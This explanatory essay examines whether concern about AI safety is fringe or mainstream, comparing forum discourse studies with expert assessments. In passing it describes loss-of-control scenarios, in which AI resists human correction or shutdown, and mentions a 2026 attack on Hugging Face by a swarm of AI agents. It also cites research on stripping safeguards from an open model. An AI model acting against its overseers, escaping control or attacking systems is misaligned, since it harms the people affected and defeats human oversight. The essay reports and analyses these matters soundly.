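# Is concern about AI safety fringe or mainstream? How online communities argue the question and how their claims compare with expert assessments

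## What the dispute is about, and four meanings of "mainstream"

Concern about AI safety is the worry that artificial intelligence could do serious harm, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. People on forums and social media have long argued over whether this worry is fringe or mainstream. Some see warnings of catastrophe as science fiction or a sales pitch for AI companies, while others see them as ordinary risk assessment, like planning for a pandemic. Much of the argument is confused because "AI safety" covers several different risks and "mainstream" has at least four meanings.

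### The risks in dispute

The most criticized claim concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The scenario usually given is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, for example in hacking or making weapons. If the harm is large enough, misuse becomes a catastrophic risk, one of mass deaths or something comparable, whether or not humanity survives. AI also already causes harm, such as biased hiring decisions, lost jobs and fake intimate images. People argue more about the size of these harms than about whether they exist.

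A person can accept one of these claims and reject the next. In May 2023 the security technologist Bruce Schneier signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two days after its release, Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with two other serious dangers, and he agreed with critics who wanted more attention for urgent harms such as inequality. Readers' comments on his post varied even more. One feared the surveillance of everyone on the planet, another feared unemployment followed by hunger and unrest, and a third described AI as inert zeroes and ones, "totally risk-free to humans".

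*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a different combination of views. It was posted on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The writer had come to accept that AI would upset the economy, but privately doubted that loss of control was plausible within a few years. That doubt ended in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

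The name of the field adds to the confusion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simplest definition, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often think and talk as if the field were something else. By the simple definition, AI safety looks ordinary. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a familiar problem in reliability engineering. Their search terms included "robust", which made such papers likely to turn up, and they left out the forums where much of the extinction debate takes place. The review therefore shows that there is a large body of conventional safety engineering, but not how conventional the extinction claim is. Gyevnar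 and Kasirzadeh also think that equating AI safety with concern about extinction does harm, because people who doubt the extinction scenario may come to resist safety measures in general.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) examines what leading AI optimists and pessimists said on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, treating existential risk, labour market disruption and harm to social relationships as separate topics. It finds that the speakers differ mostly over causes and predictions, and much less over morals. Podcast guests are not forum users, so the result may not apply to online forums. But it is consistent with the dispute over extinction, which depends largely on whether a very capable system would pursue goals that people could not override, and on how soon anyone could build one. Someone who thinks such a system would not pursue those goals can still worry about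 misuse.

### Four senses of "mainstream"

A view can be mainstream in any of these senses without being so in the others:

- The public sense: a large share of ordinary people hold it. Opinion polls measure this, though the wording of a question can move the answer.
- The expert sense: a large share of the people with relevant knowledge hold it. The difficulty is to say who those people are, since building AI systems and forecasting their effects are different skills.
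- The institutional sense: governments, companies and other bodies act on it, for instance by passing laws or setting up agencies. They may do so as a precaution, without thinking the danger likely.
- The evidential sense: good evidence and sound argument support it.

Suppose two commenters are arguing in the spring of 2023. One calls the fear of extinction from AI fringe and cites the White House press secretary, who could not suppress her laughter when asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that everyone would die (Krueger, 2023, *Facing AI extinction*). The other calls it mainstream and cites surveys in which many AI researchers gave such an outcome a real chance. Both are right, because the first is describing institutions and the second is describing experts. Neither has addressed whether AI could cause extinction.

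Only the evidential sense bears directly on that. Expert opinion bears on it indirectly, to the extent that the experts have looked into the matter. Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, takes its title from the mostly pejorative label for people who expect an AI catastrophe. Krueger recalls that in 2012 deep learning (training many-layered neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems) was itself "a fringe topic" with a handful of research groups. The conventional wisdom that neural networks did not work turned out to be wrong, which shows that a fringe position can be true. But the example lends little support to any other fringe position, because people remember deep learning and forget the many outsider ideas that came to nothing.

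Public attention is a worse guide than expert opinion. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while a similar warning from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, passed 100 million. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made the audience more receptive. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience isn't evidence for or against the claim.

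### From mailing lists to government

The worry predates the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more efficient. Films then brought the idea to a mass audience. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a thread on the effective altruists' forum, one contributor argues that safety researchers should not take much credit for making the idea familiar, citing *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999).

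Sustained discussion began online, on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4 and, from 2009, on LessWrong, a forum founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* dates the community from the early 2000s and links it to effective altruism and to longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count morally as much as people now. Universities became involved later. According to the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI could become vastly more intelligent than people and would then probably wipe them out. That October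 Elon Musk guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. Many recognised AI experts later signed a mildly worded open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit. It said that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely.

Krueger was then a student in one of the world's leading deep-learning groups. When he arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013, he knew the arguments about AI takeover from what he calls "obscure corners of the internet". He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. Mostly, he writes, they had not thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy. *Superintelligence* made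 the subject hard to avoid for researchers who found the press coverage ignorant and annoying. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, attributed the concerns to people reading too much science fiction and played them down on Radio Canada. Bengio sent the broadcast to the group's mailing list with an article critical of the open letter. Krueger objected, and the thread grew to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger says that in those years almost everyone he raised the matter with mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

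This is one participant's memory, more than a decade later, and Krueger is not neutral. *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, by Mattila, reports that Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. He admits that he does not remember the conversation over drinks very well, though he reproduces his own email from the thread. Texts from the period partly support his account. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a paper for university teachers, cites a discussion of why many AI practitioners did not worry about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence outruns human control. The paper itself judges the probability low and the stakes extremely high, which is dismissive but hardly mocking. People also argued the question openly. The bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021),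 a survey of the doubters, lists an October 2016 talk titled *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* and, from the following week, a defence of the worry by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. By then, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), long-term safety concerns had "entered the mainstream media". The subject had press coverage and at least one eminent academic advocate years before most people in Krueger's field would take it up.

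Money and chatbots changed the standing of AI safety concerns. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to longtermist causes. His exchange soon went bankrupt, but *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats his commitment as one reason the ideas spread. ChatGPT came out late that year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, and collected over 30,000 signatures. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile account of that year's "AI panic", says that many signers did not believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other worries.

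The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its statement on 30 May 2023. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Bengio, who had by now changed his mind, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. It adds that the harms people already suffer from AI need attention too. Krueger says that he initiated the statement. The statement's declared purpose was to create "common knowledge" that experts took the severest risks seriously, so that others would find it easier to speak up. On LessWrong, the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of views considered acceptable in public.

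A list of eminent names works well for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of expert opinion because nobody counted the experts who declined, and Schneier's case shows that people do not always believe what they sign. The linguist Emily Bender rejected the statement outright. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes her saying that the signers, like villains in *Scooby-Doo*, cry "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, biased systems and wasted energy.

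In November 2023 the United States, whose spokeswoman had laughed in the spring, joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, where Krueger spent six months on the founding work before leaving in early 2024.

### The groups in the argument

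Safety researchers are the group outsiders most often picture as believers in doom. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes them as a camp, including Hinton and Bengio, that fears AI could kill or enslave everyone. Their own views seem less uniform. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with a small sample of 17 specialists, found more opposition than the interviewer expected to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. AI ethics scholars study bias, injustice and the accountability of the companies that build AI, and many resent the attention that extinction risk receives.

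Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, challenge the caricature of these two camps but find real differences between them. They suggest that the root disagreement, over how likely AI is to escape control, leads to others over urgency, money and good faith, since a person who finds the scenario impossible may doubt that anyone sincerely fears it. The camps' values also differ: safety work tends to aim at helping the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work tends to focus on those who bear the heaviest burdens now. Yet both camps think that AI companies neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same regulations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,550 papers from the two fields and found a similar mix of differences and shared concerns. Ethics papers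 focused on injustice and tangible harms, and safety papers on anticipating risks from new capabilities, but papers in both fields treated opaque systems and weak governance as problems.

The overlap between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics depends on how it is measured. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and calculated that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Their table also shows that 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had a mixed record. The test was generous, since a single keyword from the other field's list counted as "mixed", but the figure is hard to reconcile with two entirely separate camps. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who warns against equating safety with extinction risk, also signed the extinction statement.

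Bristow and colleagues list many other groups. Accelerationists, often under the label "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), want AI development to go faster, while the "d/acc" variant prioritises technologies that help defenders. Sceptics doubt the assumption, shared by safety researchers and accelerationists, that AI will be very powerful. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, describes large language models as programs that return strings "deemed algorithmically likely" to satisfy a prompt, and regards talk of a revolution as fantasy. The blogger behind Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, also calls himself a sceptic, but says that AI is already hurting people through disinformation, faulty facial recognition and invented court cases. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), critics of the extinction claim have made their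 case mainly in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, and hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. The academic literature is therefore lopsided, although researchers seldom write papers against ideas they don't think are worth addressing.

Most people who argue about AI online belong to none of these groups. In *AI is either going to save us or kill us. Or both*, a Boing Boing forum thread, one user worries mainly that hostile states and ransomware gangs will turn AI into a weapon. Another calls Yudkowsky clownish but thinks a person can justifiably be a doomer with Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman in charge.

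## What is said on the forums, and how each forum's rules select it

People who follow the AI debate on LessWrong can get the opposite impression of what reasonable people think from those who follow it on Bluesky, a social network popular with the American left. Long technical essays about extinction are normal on LessWrong, while Bluesky users more often joke about it. Neither site is a representative sample of public opinion, because each has a particular group of writers, and moderators, voters and ranking software determine which of their posts others see.

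### How a post becomes visible

A post reaches a large audience only after its author has joined the site, moderators have let the post stand, other users have voted on it or replied to it, and software has used those reactions to decide where it appears and for how long. A view may be rare on a forum's front page because few members hold it, because moderators remove it, or because members vote it down, and readers can't tell which from the front page alone.

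LessWrong attracts an unusual group of people. Its 2023 community survey had 558 respondents with a median age of 29. Of these, 89.3 per cent gave their sex at birth as male, 56.5 per cent worked in computing, and 63.9 per cent accepted consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The respondents were a small part of the audience, since the site gets close to 1.7 million visits a month, and they were probably among its keenest members. The survey's average IQ of 134 is even less reliable, because only a quarter of the respondents supplied a score. Still, consequentialists have a ready reason to care about a small chance of an enormous loss. If the wider membership resembles the respondents, it would probably listen to the extinction argument even if the site had no rules.

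LessWrong's rules are stricter than most forums'. Moderators check every newcomer's first contribution for quality and fit with the community's standards. Members then vote posts and comments up or down, and a vote counts for more if the voter has a lot of karma, the total votes a person has received. If a veteran's vote were worth five points and a newcomer's one, one veteran could cancel out five newcomers. The system rewards effort, charitable reading of opponents and reasoning in probabilities, and it keeps out many poor contributions. It also gives the most influence to people whose writing earlier voters liked. A careful critic can earn karma too, but one who doesn't know the local vocabulary has to impress members who do. Since 2022, LessWrong has let people vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. This helps, although people tend to rate a comment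 higher when they agree with it.

Reddit consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, each with volunteer moderators who set their own rules. Everyone's vote has the same weight, but timing matters a great deal. Under the ranking formula Reddit published before closing its source code in 2017, a post's rank depended on its age and on the logarithm of its upvotes minus its downvotes. The first ten net votes therefore raised a post as much as the next ninety, and a post that was 12.5 hours newer needed only a tenth as many votes to rank equally. A handful of early readers could decide whether anyone else saw a post. Reddit has changed its feeds since then, but most of a subreddit's voters are still people who chose to subscribe to it. A warning about extinction that does well on r/AIDangers may do badly on a subreddit for people eager for the next model.

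Hacker News, a site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, is read by programmers and company founders. Newcomers can vote comments up but must earn karma before they can vote them down. The ranking divides a story's points by a power of its age, so even popular stories fade within a day or so. Readers can flag a story, moderators can intervene, and software lowers the rank of discussions that look overheated. A long argument about AI doom can therefore drop off the front page while many people still want to continue it.

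X, by contrast, does not review newcomers' first posts, and software picks what appears in each user's main feed. The code that the company released in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, estimated how likely a user was to like, repost or reply to a post, and gave a reply far more weight than a like. A furious reply counted as much as a friendly one, unless the user also reported the post or asked to see fewer like it. The company has since changed the system, but under any ranking of this type, a post that enrages half its readers can spread further than one that all of them mildly approve of. This favours the most certain doomers and the most scornful sceptics over someone who thinks the risk is 2 per cent and worth spending some money on.

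r/SneerClub began as a subreddit for mocking LessWrong and related communities, and many of its regulars moved to their own site after Reddit's dispute with its moderators in 2023. Members quote the silliest or most offensive things they can find on LessWrong and add a joke, and they don't welcome visitors who come to argue. Their selections are a poor guide to the typical LessWrong post, but SneerClub users also notice things that LessWrong's own voters have reason to overlook. It would be equally misleading for LessWrong users to treat SneerClub's crudest insults as the sceptics' best arguments.

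### How the safety community grew beyond its forums

LessWrong users also work, publish and compete for money together. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues studied this activity on web forums and in the career advice that goes with them, in AI forecasting, in research papers and in prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

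They begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and decides to make a career of reducing AI's risks. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in the evenings reads safety papers posted on the same forums. A student who found *Superintelligence* silly would have stopped going to the meetings, so the sceptics in this story leave without anyone having to keep them out.

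Forecasts, papers and prizes each select people differently. Participants on a forecasting site have to give a probability and a date, and someone who thinks "artificial general intelligence" is a meaningless phrase is unlikely to give either. A prize's sponsor chooses the question and the judges. When a paper first appears on a forum, its first critics are the forum's members, who are often well informed and quick to respond but mostly agree with the author that the subject is important.

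*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of practice that would require researchers to share their work publicly and document it well enough for outsiders to challenge it. Drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, the paper argues that close-knit networks and shared jargon give a fairly small group a large say in policy, and that this group relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, the researchers escaped the baggage of academia but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

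A claim from an insular community can still be true. Particle physicists also share a jargon and rely on one another's reputations, but experiments usually test their claims eventually. Narrower claims about AI, such as whether a chatbot helps people make weapons, can also be tested, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time for the answer to be useful. Readers therefore have to rely more on the judgement of the people making the forecast, so how those people came together matters more than it would in physics.

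### What LessWrong users wrote about before and after ChatGPT

Critics often describe LessWrong as a place for science fiction about runaway machines. Researchers measured how accurate that description was and whether ChatGPT changed it. They downloaded 901 posts with the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and had 884 left after cleaning the data.

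They first read a small number of posts closely, starting with the most upvoted ones in two topics, and found two ways of talking about risk. Posts about "abstract" risk dealt with future systems and reasoned like philosophy papers. The danger came from the AI itself, so this category is close to loss of control. Posts about "tangible" risk dealt with current systems and relied on demonstrations. The danger usually came from people with bad intentions, so this category is close to misuse. The researchers' example of a tangible post reported an experiment on removing the safeguards from an openly released model. Their example of an abstract post argued that very ambitious plans are dangerous in themselves, regardless of the internal workings of the machine that carries them out.

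A program then sorted all the posts by comparing them with example sentences. The researchers wrote 32 for each category and used a small language model to turn every sentence and post into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. A post's score for a category was 0.7 times its similarity to the closest example plus 0.3 times its average similarity to all 32, and the program assigned the post to the category with the higher score. Because many posts dealt with both kinds of risk, the researchers also subtracted each post's abstract score from its tangible score to get a "tangible lean" between −1 and +1.

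To check the program, three of the researchers sorted 40 posts by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The program matched their verdict on 34 of the 40 posts, or 85 per cent. Any two of the three had agreed only 80.1 per cent of the time before the discussion, so the program did rather well on a task that people find hard. But with only 40 posts, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 71 and 93 per cent, and the researchers who checked the categories had also invented them.

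The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 per cent in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent in the year after, so about three in five posts in the later year were still abstract. A stricter comparison kept only the posts whose winning score was at least 0.35, which made up 55 per cent of the data. Among these posts, the average lean towards tangible risk rose by 0.0443. That is small on a scale from −1 to +1, but the scores were tightly bunched, and the rise was 0.41 times their typical spread, a ratio called the effect size. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post from the later year leans further towards tangible risk than a random post from the earlier year about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the effect size were zero.

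For the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the effect size was 0.29, or about 58 per cent by the same calculation. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only posts that scored 0.45 or more. The two results also overlap, because every post written after GPT-4's release was also written after ChatGPT's, and a steady drift over the two years could produce both.

The study may overstate the change. At least one of the model sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT, a word no post could contain before the product existed. Later posts would therefore have moved closer to the "tangible" sentences even if people had gone on worrying about the same things. The case for dropping low-scoring posts is also weak. The researchers noted that half of the program's mistakes on the test posts had scores below 0.25, but that was only three mistakes out of six. The direction of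 the shift is still believable, since all four of the study's measures agreed and people could hardly have written about the misuse of ChatGPT before they had it.

The researchers also asked whether the two kinds of post came from different groups of people. They counted the people who had written at least one post of each kind, then repeated the count using increasingly strict standards for a clear example. The overlap fell from 94 per cent at low thresholds to 2.3 per cent at the highest. They concluded that LessWrong has a shared discussion in which very few people write about only one sort of risk.

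The figures are weak evidence either way. A strict threshold removes most of the posts, and an author with only one post left can't have written in both categories, so the overlap would fall sharply even if everyone on the site had identical interests. The 2.3 per cent is therefore not evidence of rival camps. The 94 per cent is hard to reconcile with the number of posts. At most about 350 posts counted as tangible, so even if a different person had written each one, no more than four in five of the roughly 450 authors could have written a tangible post. The figure must describe a narrower group, perhaps people with several posts, or some posts must have been counted in both categories. The overlap also concerns subjects rather than opinions, since an essay that attacks the idea of AI takeover would count as abstract, just like one that defends it.

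### Reddit's many audiences

Reddit users were discussing loss of control long before ChatGPT. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. This rise is based on only 231 such mentions over the whole period.

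To find out whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that contained the words "artificial intelligence". The share about loss of control also rose on Reddit. They checked 100 posts and found the program was right about 80 per cent of the time when it flagged one. They did not report how many it missed, and a program trained on newspaper prose probably missed a lot of slang. The two trends are also not independent, because Reddit users read and share the news. Elon Musk's 2014 remark that AI was an existential threat, for example, would have shown up in both. The Reddit results do show that loss of control was already a growing topic on a general-interest site when Krueger's colleagues in Montreal were laughing at it.

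*Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (Yang, Han and Diesner, 2025) covers 26 AI subreddits from 2005 to early 2023 and sorts topics by how interest in them changed over time. Interest in self-driving cars faded, and interest in the Metaverse rose and then fell. Discussions of such topics were not broad, deep or controversial. Rising topics, such as the replacement of workers, and recurring ones, such as AI and civilisation, mostly had at least one of those qualities. The recurring interest in civilisation suggests that sweeping questions about AI come up regularly in these subreddits and did not start with ChatGPT. But people who join an AI subreddit are already interested in AI, and the data end a few months after ChatGPT came out.

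For *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits between the release of ChatGPT and 8 June 2023. A program grouped the comments into 232 topics. The largest, with 1,488 comments, was about whether AI is conscious or intelligent, and the rest of the top ten included games, art, OpenAI's business and jobs. Neither extinction nor misuse had its own topic in the top ten, although people may have raised them under headings such as AI's impact on society. Extinction seems to have been a minor subject on Reddit as a whole, even though it was in the news that spring, when the Center for AI Safety's statement and the open letter calling for a pause were published.

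"Reddit as a whole" overstates the breadth of the sample, however, since a fifth of the comments came from r/singularity, a subreddit for people who expect or hope for a technological singularity. Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to label each comment positive, neutral or negative. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT, while negative comments were more common on r/technology, r/Futurology and r/slatestarcodex, which grew up around a blog popular with LessWrong readers. Someone could therefore make Reddit appear to favor or oppose AI by choosing which subreddit to sample.

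The same study's weakest result is its claim that technology communities are more polarised than others. It compares only the ten busiest subreddits. The "non-tech" group consists of r/Futurology, r/slatestarcodex and r/wallstreetbets, a forum for high-risk stock trading, and users of at least two of these frequently discuss technology. The technology group did use more words for both positive and negative emotions, but a community can be emotional without being divided, and the difference may come from the language normal in each community.

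Newer data cover a much narrower part of Reddit. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction from 2023 to 2025. They used language models to help assign each post one main theme. The counts in their table of themes add up to only 1,185 posts, just under half of those collected. Of these, 38.57 per cent were about trouble with self-control, including addiction, relapse and attempts to cope, and 12.32 per cent, or 146 posts, were about existential risk and AI systems with the wrong goals.

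Zhu and colleagues combined posts from a forum about the dangers of AI in general and a forum about compulsive chatbot use, and the share of posts about existential risk depends largely on that mix. More posts from r/ChatbotAddiction would lower the share even if nobody changed their mind, so a low share is weak evidence that people who worry about AI don't worry much about extinction. The emotions in the posts are more informative. Fear was most prominent in posts about control and technical risk, while sadness and disgust were most prominent in posts about compulsive use. One user described terror and panic after listening to experts talk about AI risk.

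### X, Bluesky and Truth Social

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI in general. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and nearly 1.4 million posts from verified accounts on Twitter (now X) up to April 2023. They also interviewed 44 people who worked in AI, holding 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen people took part both times.

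The central idea is the frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. Anthis and colleagues found that people argued over frames in three debates. The debate about method is over whether engineers build AI from the top down, with rules from human experts, or let abilities emerge from data and computing power. The debate about mind is over whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. The debate about morality is over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

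People's positions in one debate tend to affect their positions in another. An interviewee identified as Sergio said that AI was still a tool and that talk of AI coworkers was mostly marketing. He also said he switched off completely when he heard words like "catastrophic". Loss of control is hard to picture for someone who sees AI as a tool, because tools do not want anything. Another interviewee, Raymond, worried about AI as a mere tool because it could not refuse an order. He thought that an evil and creative person with the right connections could already do a lot of damage. People who did discuss the ethics of AI mostly stressed either its benefits or its risks and seldom weighed the two together.

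Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a warning can backfire as it spreads. People may shorten "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" to "Superintelligence is coming", which is good news for investors. Their best-known example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start the company, although Yudkowsky wants AI development to slow down. They offer this as a plausible mechanism but did not measure it. It is consistent with how short posts on the site are, averaging 24 words in their sample, and would help explain why sceptics so often hear safety warnings as advertising.

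Both of their sources over-represent people with some standing. They recruited the interviewees through LinkedIn events, and for most of the period Twitter gave verified status mainly to journalists, companies, politicians and celebrities. The researchers also built models from unverified tweets for comparison and found similar topics with more noise. This similarity makes the list of frames more credible, but it can't show how many ordinary users held any of them.

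The largest recent count is informal. Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, started from about 50 X accounts that they considered serious about AI, followed the links between accounts to find other influential ones, and ended with 400,000 posts from about 740 people. They left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. An AI model summarised each person's views, and the summaries fell into five groups:

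- A safety establishment that expects very capable AI within five to ten years and thinks that good institutions and engineering can contain the danger.
- People with a high P(doom), meaning a high stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, who want an international halt.
- Builders who want to scale up AI quickly and regard safety as an engineering problem to solve along the way.
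- Supporters of open models, who fear the concentration of power in a few companies.
- Sceptics who doubt that current methods lead to general intelligence and want more attention for present harms.

These groups resemble the ones Bristow and colleagues described in 2024, except that the people who take catastrophe seriously are split in two. Members of the safety establishment want to keep building AI under supervision, while people with a high P(doom) think much of that supervision is for show. Outsiders who call both groups doomers miss one of the sharpest disputes on the site. The analysis doesn't report the groups' sizes, which would not have meant much because it began with a hand-picked list.

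Brooks and Dupuis also compared Bluesky with Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, to see how the left and the right talk about AI outside these circles. They gathered about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, and had GPT-5 extract claims from 10,000 posts from each. Bluesky users mostly treated AI as hype and ridiculed worries about AI safety. Views on Truth Social were more varied, and some users cited Yudkowsky and other pessimists in good faith. Users of both sites distrusted technology billionaires and feared surveillance and deepfakes.

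The main figure from this comparison is unreliable. According to the text, 64 per cent of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, against 15 per cent on Truth Social. A reader pointed out that the accompanying graph shows the 64 per cent as only "somewhat negative" and gives Truth Social the larger share of very negative claims. Dupuis agreed that this was worth pointing out, called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory" and said that the Truth Social data were not very good, but remained confident that hardly anyone on Bluesky praises AI. That more modest finding is probably right, as a manual search also found almost no clear praise.

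### What the counts leave out

Most of these studies collect their material by keyword, so their results depend on the keywords chosen. A search for "artificial intelligence" misses people who write only "AI", while a search for "AI" also picks up complaints about computer-controlled opponents in video games. Qi and colleagues searched mainly for general terms and product names, and included no words such as "extinction" or "alignment", so their sample probably contains more discussion of using chatbots than of AI's risks to human survival. Their program also identified gaming and strategy as the main AI topic on r/wallstreetbets. This may be a mistake, because traders there also use "play" to mean a bet on a stock.

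Forum comments also leave out the people who read but never write. r/singularity had more than 955,000 members in 2023, and its comments in the same sample came from 2,674 of them. On r/aiwars, where people argue about AI art, 249 users wrote 1,227 comments. People with strong feelings are more likely to post, and Zhu and colleagues warn that their data may over-represent extreme experiences for that reason. A national poll also reaches people who would never post.

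Measures of sentiment confuse dislike of a subject with a view about its risks. One comment that Qi and colleagues give as an example of negative sentiment dismisses AI as a marketing buzzword. That is nearly the opposite of expecting AI to cause a catastrophe, yet the totals count both views as negative. The same problem arises on a larger scale with Bluesky, whose users are hostile to AI and also scornful of AI safety. Topic models have a similar weakness. In the tweets that Anthis and colleagues studied, the words closest to the topic of existential risk included both "destroy" and "utopia".

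None of these studies looks at Hacker News or SneerClub on its own, or at YouTube comments, Discord servers and private group chats, where moderation and voting work differently or don't exist. Nearly all of the material is in English, and it is getting old. The LessWrong data end in November 2023, the tweets from verified accounts end in April of that year, and even the newest counts stop before the Hugging Face attack. The LessWrong study collected the number of votes for every post, but its main results weight all posts equally, as do the Reddit counts. Jacob Coxon's resignation message would count as much in such a tally as a reply that nobody read.

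## What experts say, and how firm their assessments are

People who argue about AI risk online often appeal to "the experts" but can mean different things by it. One commenter cites a survey in which researchers gave extinction a 5 or 10 per cent chance. Another cites an international panel that judged today's systems incapable of escaping human control, and a third a company's announcement about how dangerous its newest model is. All three can be right, because surveys, reviews of evidence and tests of a single model are used to answer different questions.

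### Surveys, reviews and tests

An opinion survey records what people believe, without requiring them to give reasons or to have studied the subject. It can show how common a belief is among the people who answered, and so refute a claim such as "nobody who works on AI takes this seriously", but it can't show that the belief is correct, especially when it concerns something that has never happened.

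An evidence review panel reads the published studies, debates them and writes a report that most of its members can accept. Its conclusions can support claims about what researchers know and what they don't. These reports tend to be cautious because many people have to agree on them, and they become outdated within months because the field moves so fast.

AI developers test their own models by giving them tasks and comparing the results with thresholds the companies set themselves, usually for help with weapons or hacking. Such a test can show what one model did under particular conditions, but it doesn't estimate the probability of extinction. A result below the threshold is weak evidence of safety if the testers missed a way to draw out the model's abilities. A company may also treat a threshold as crossed because it can't rule that out, and people sometimes mistake this precaution for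 a finding that the model crossed it.

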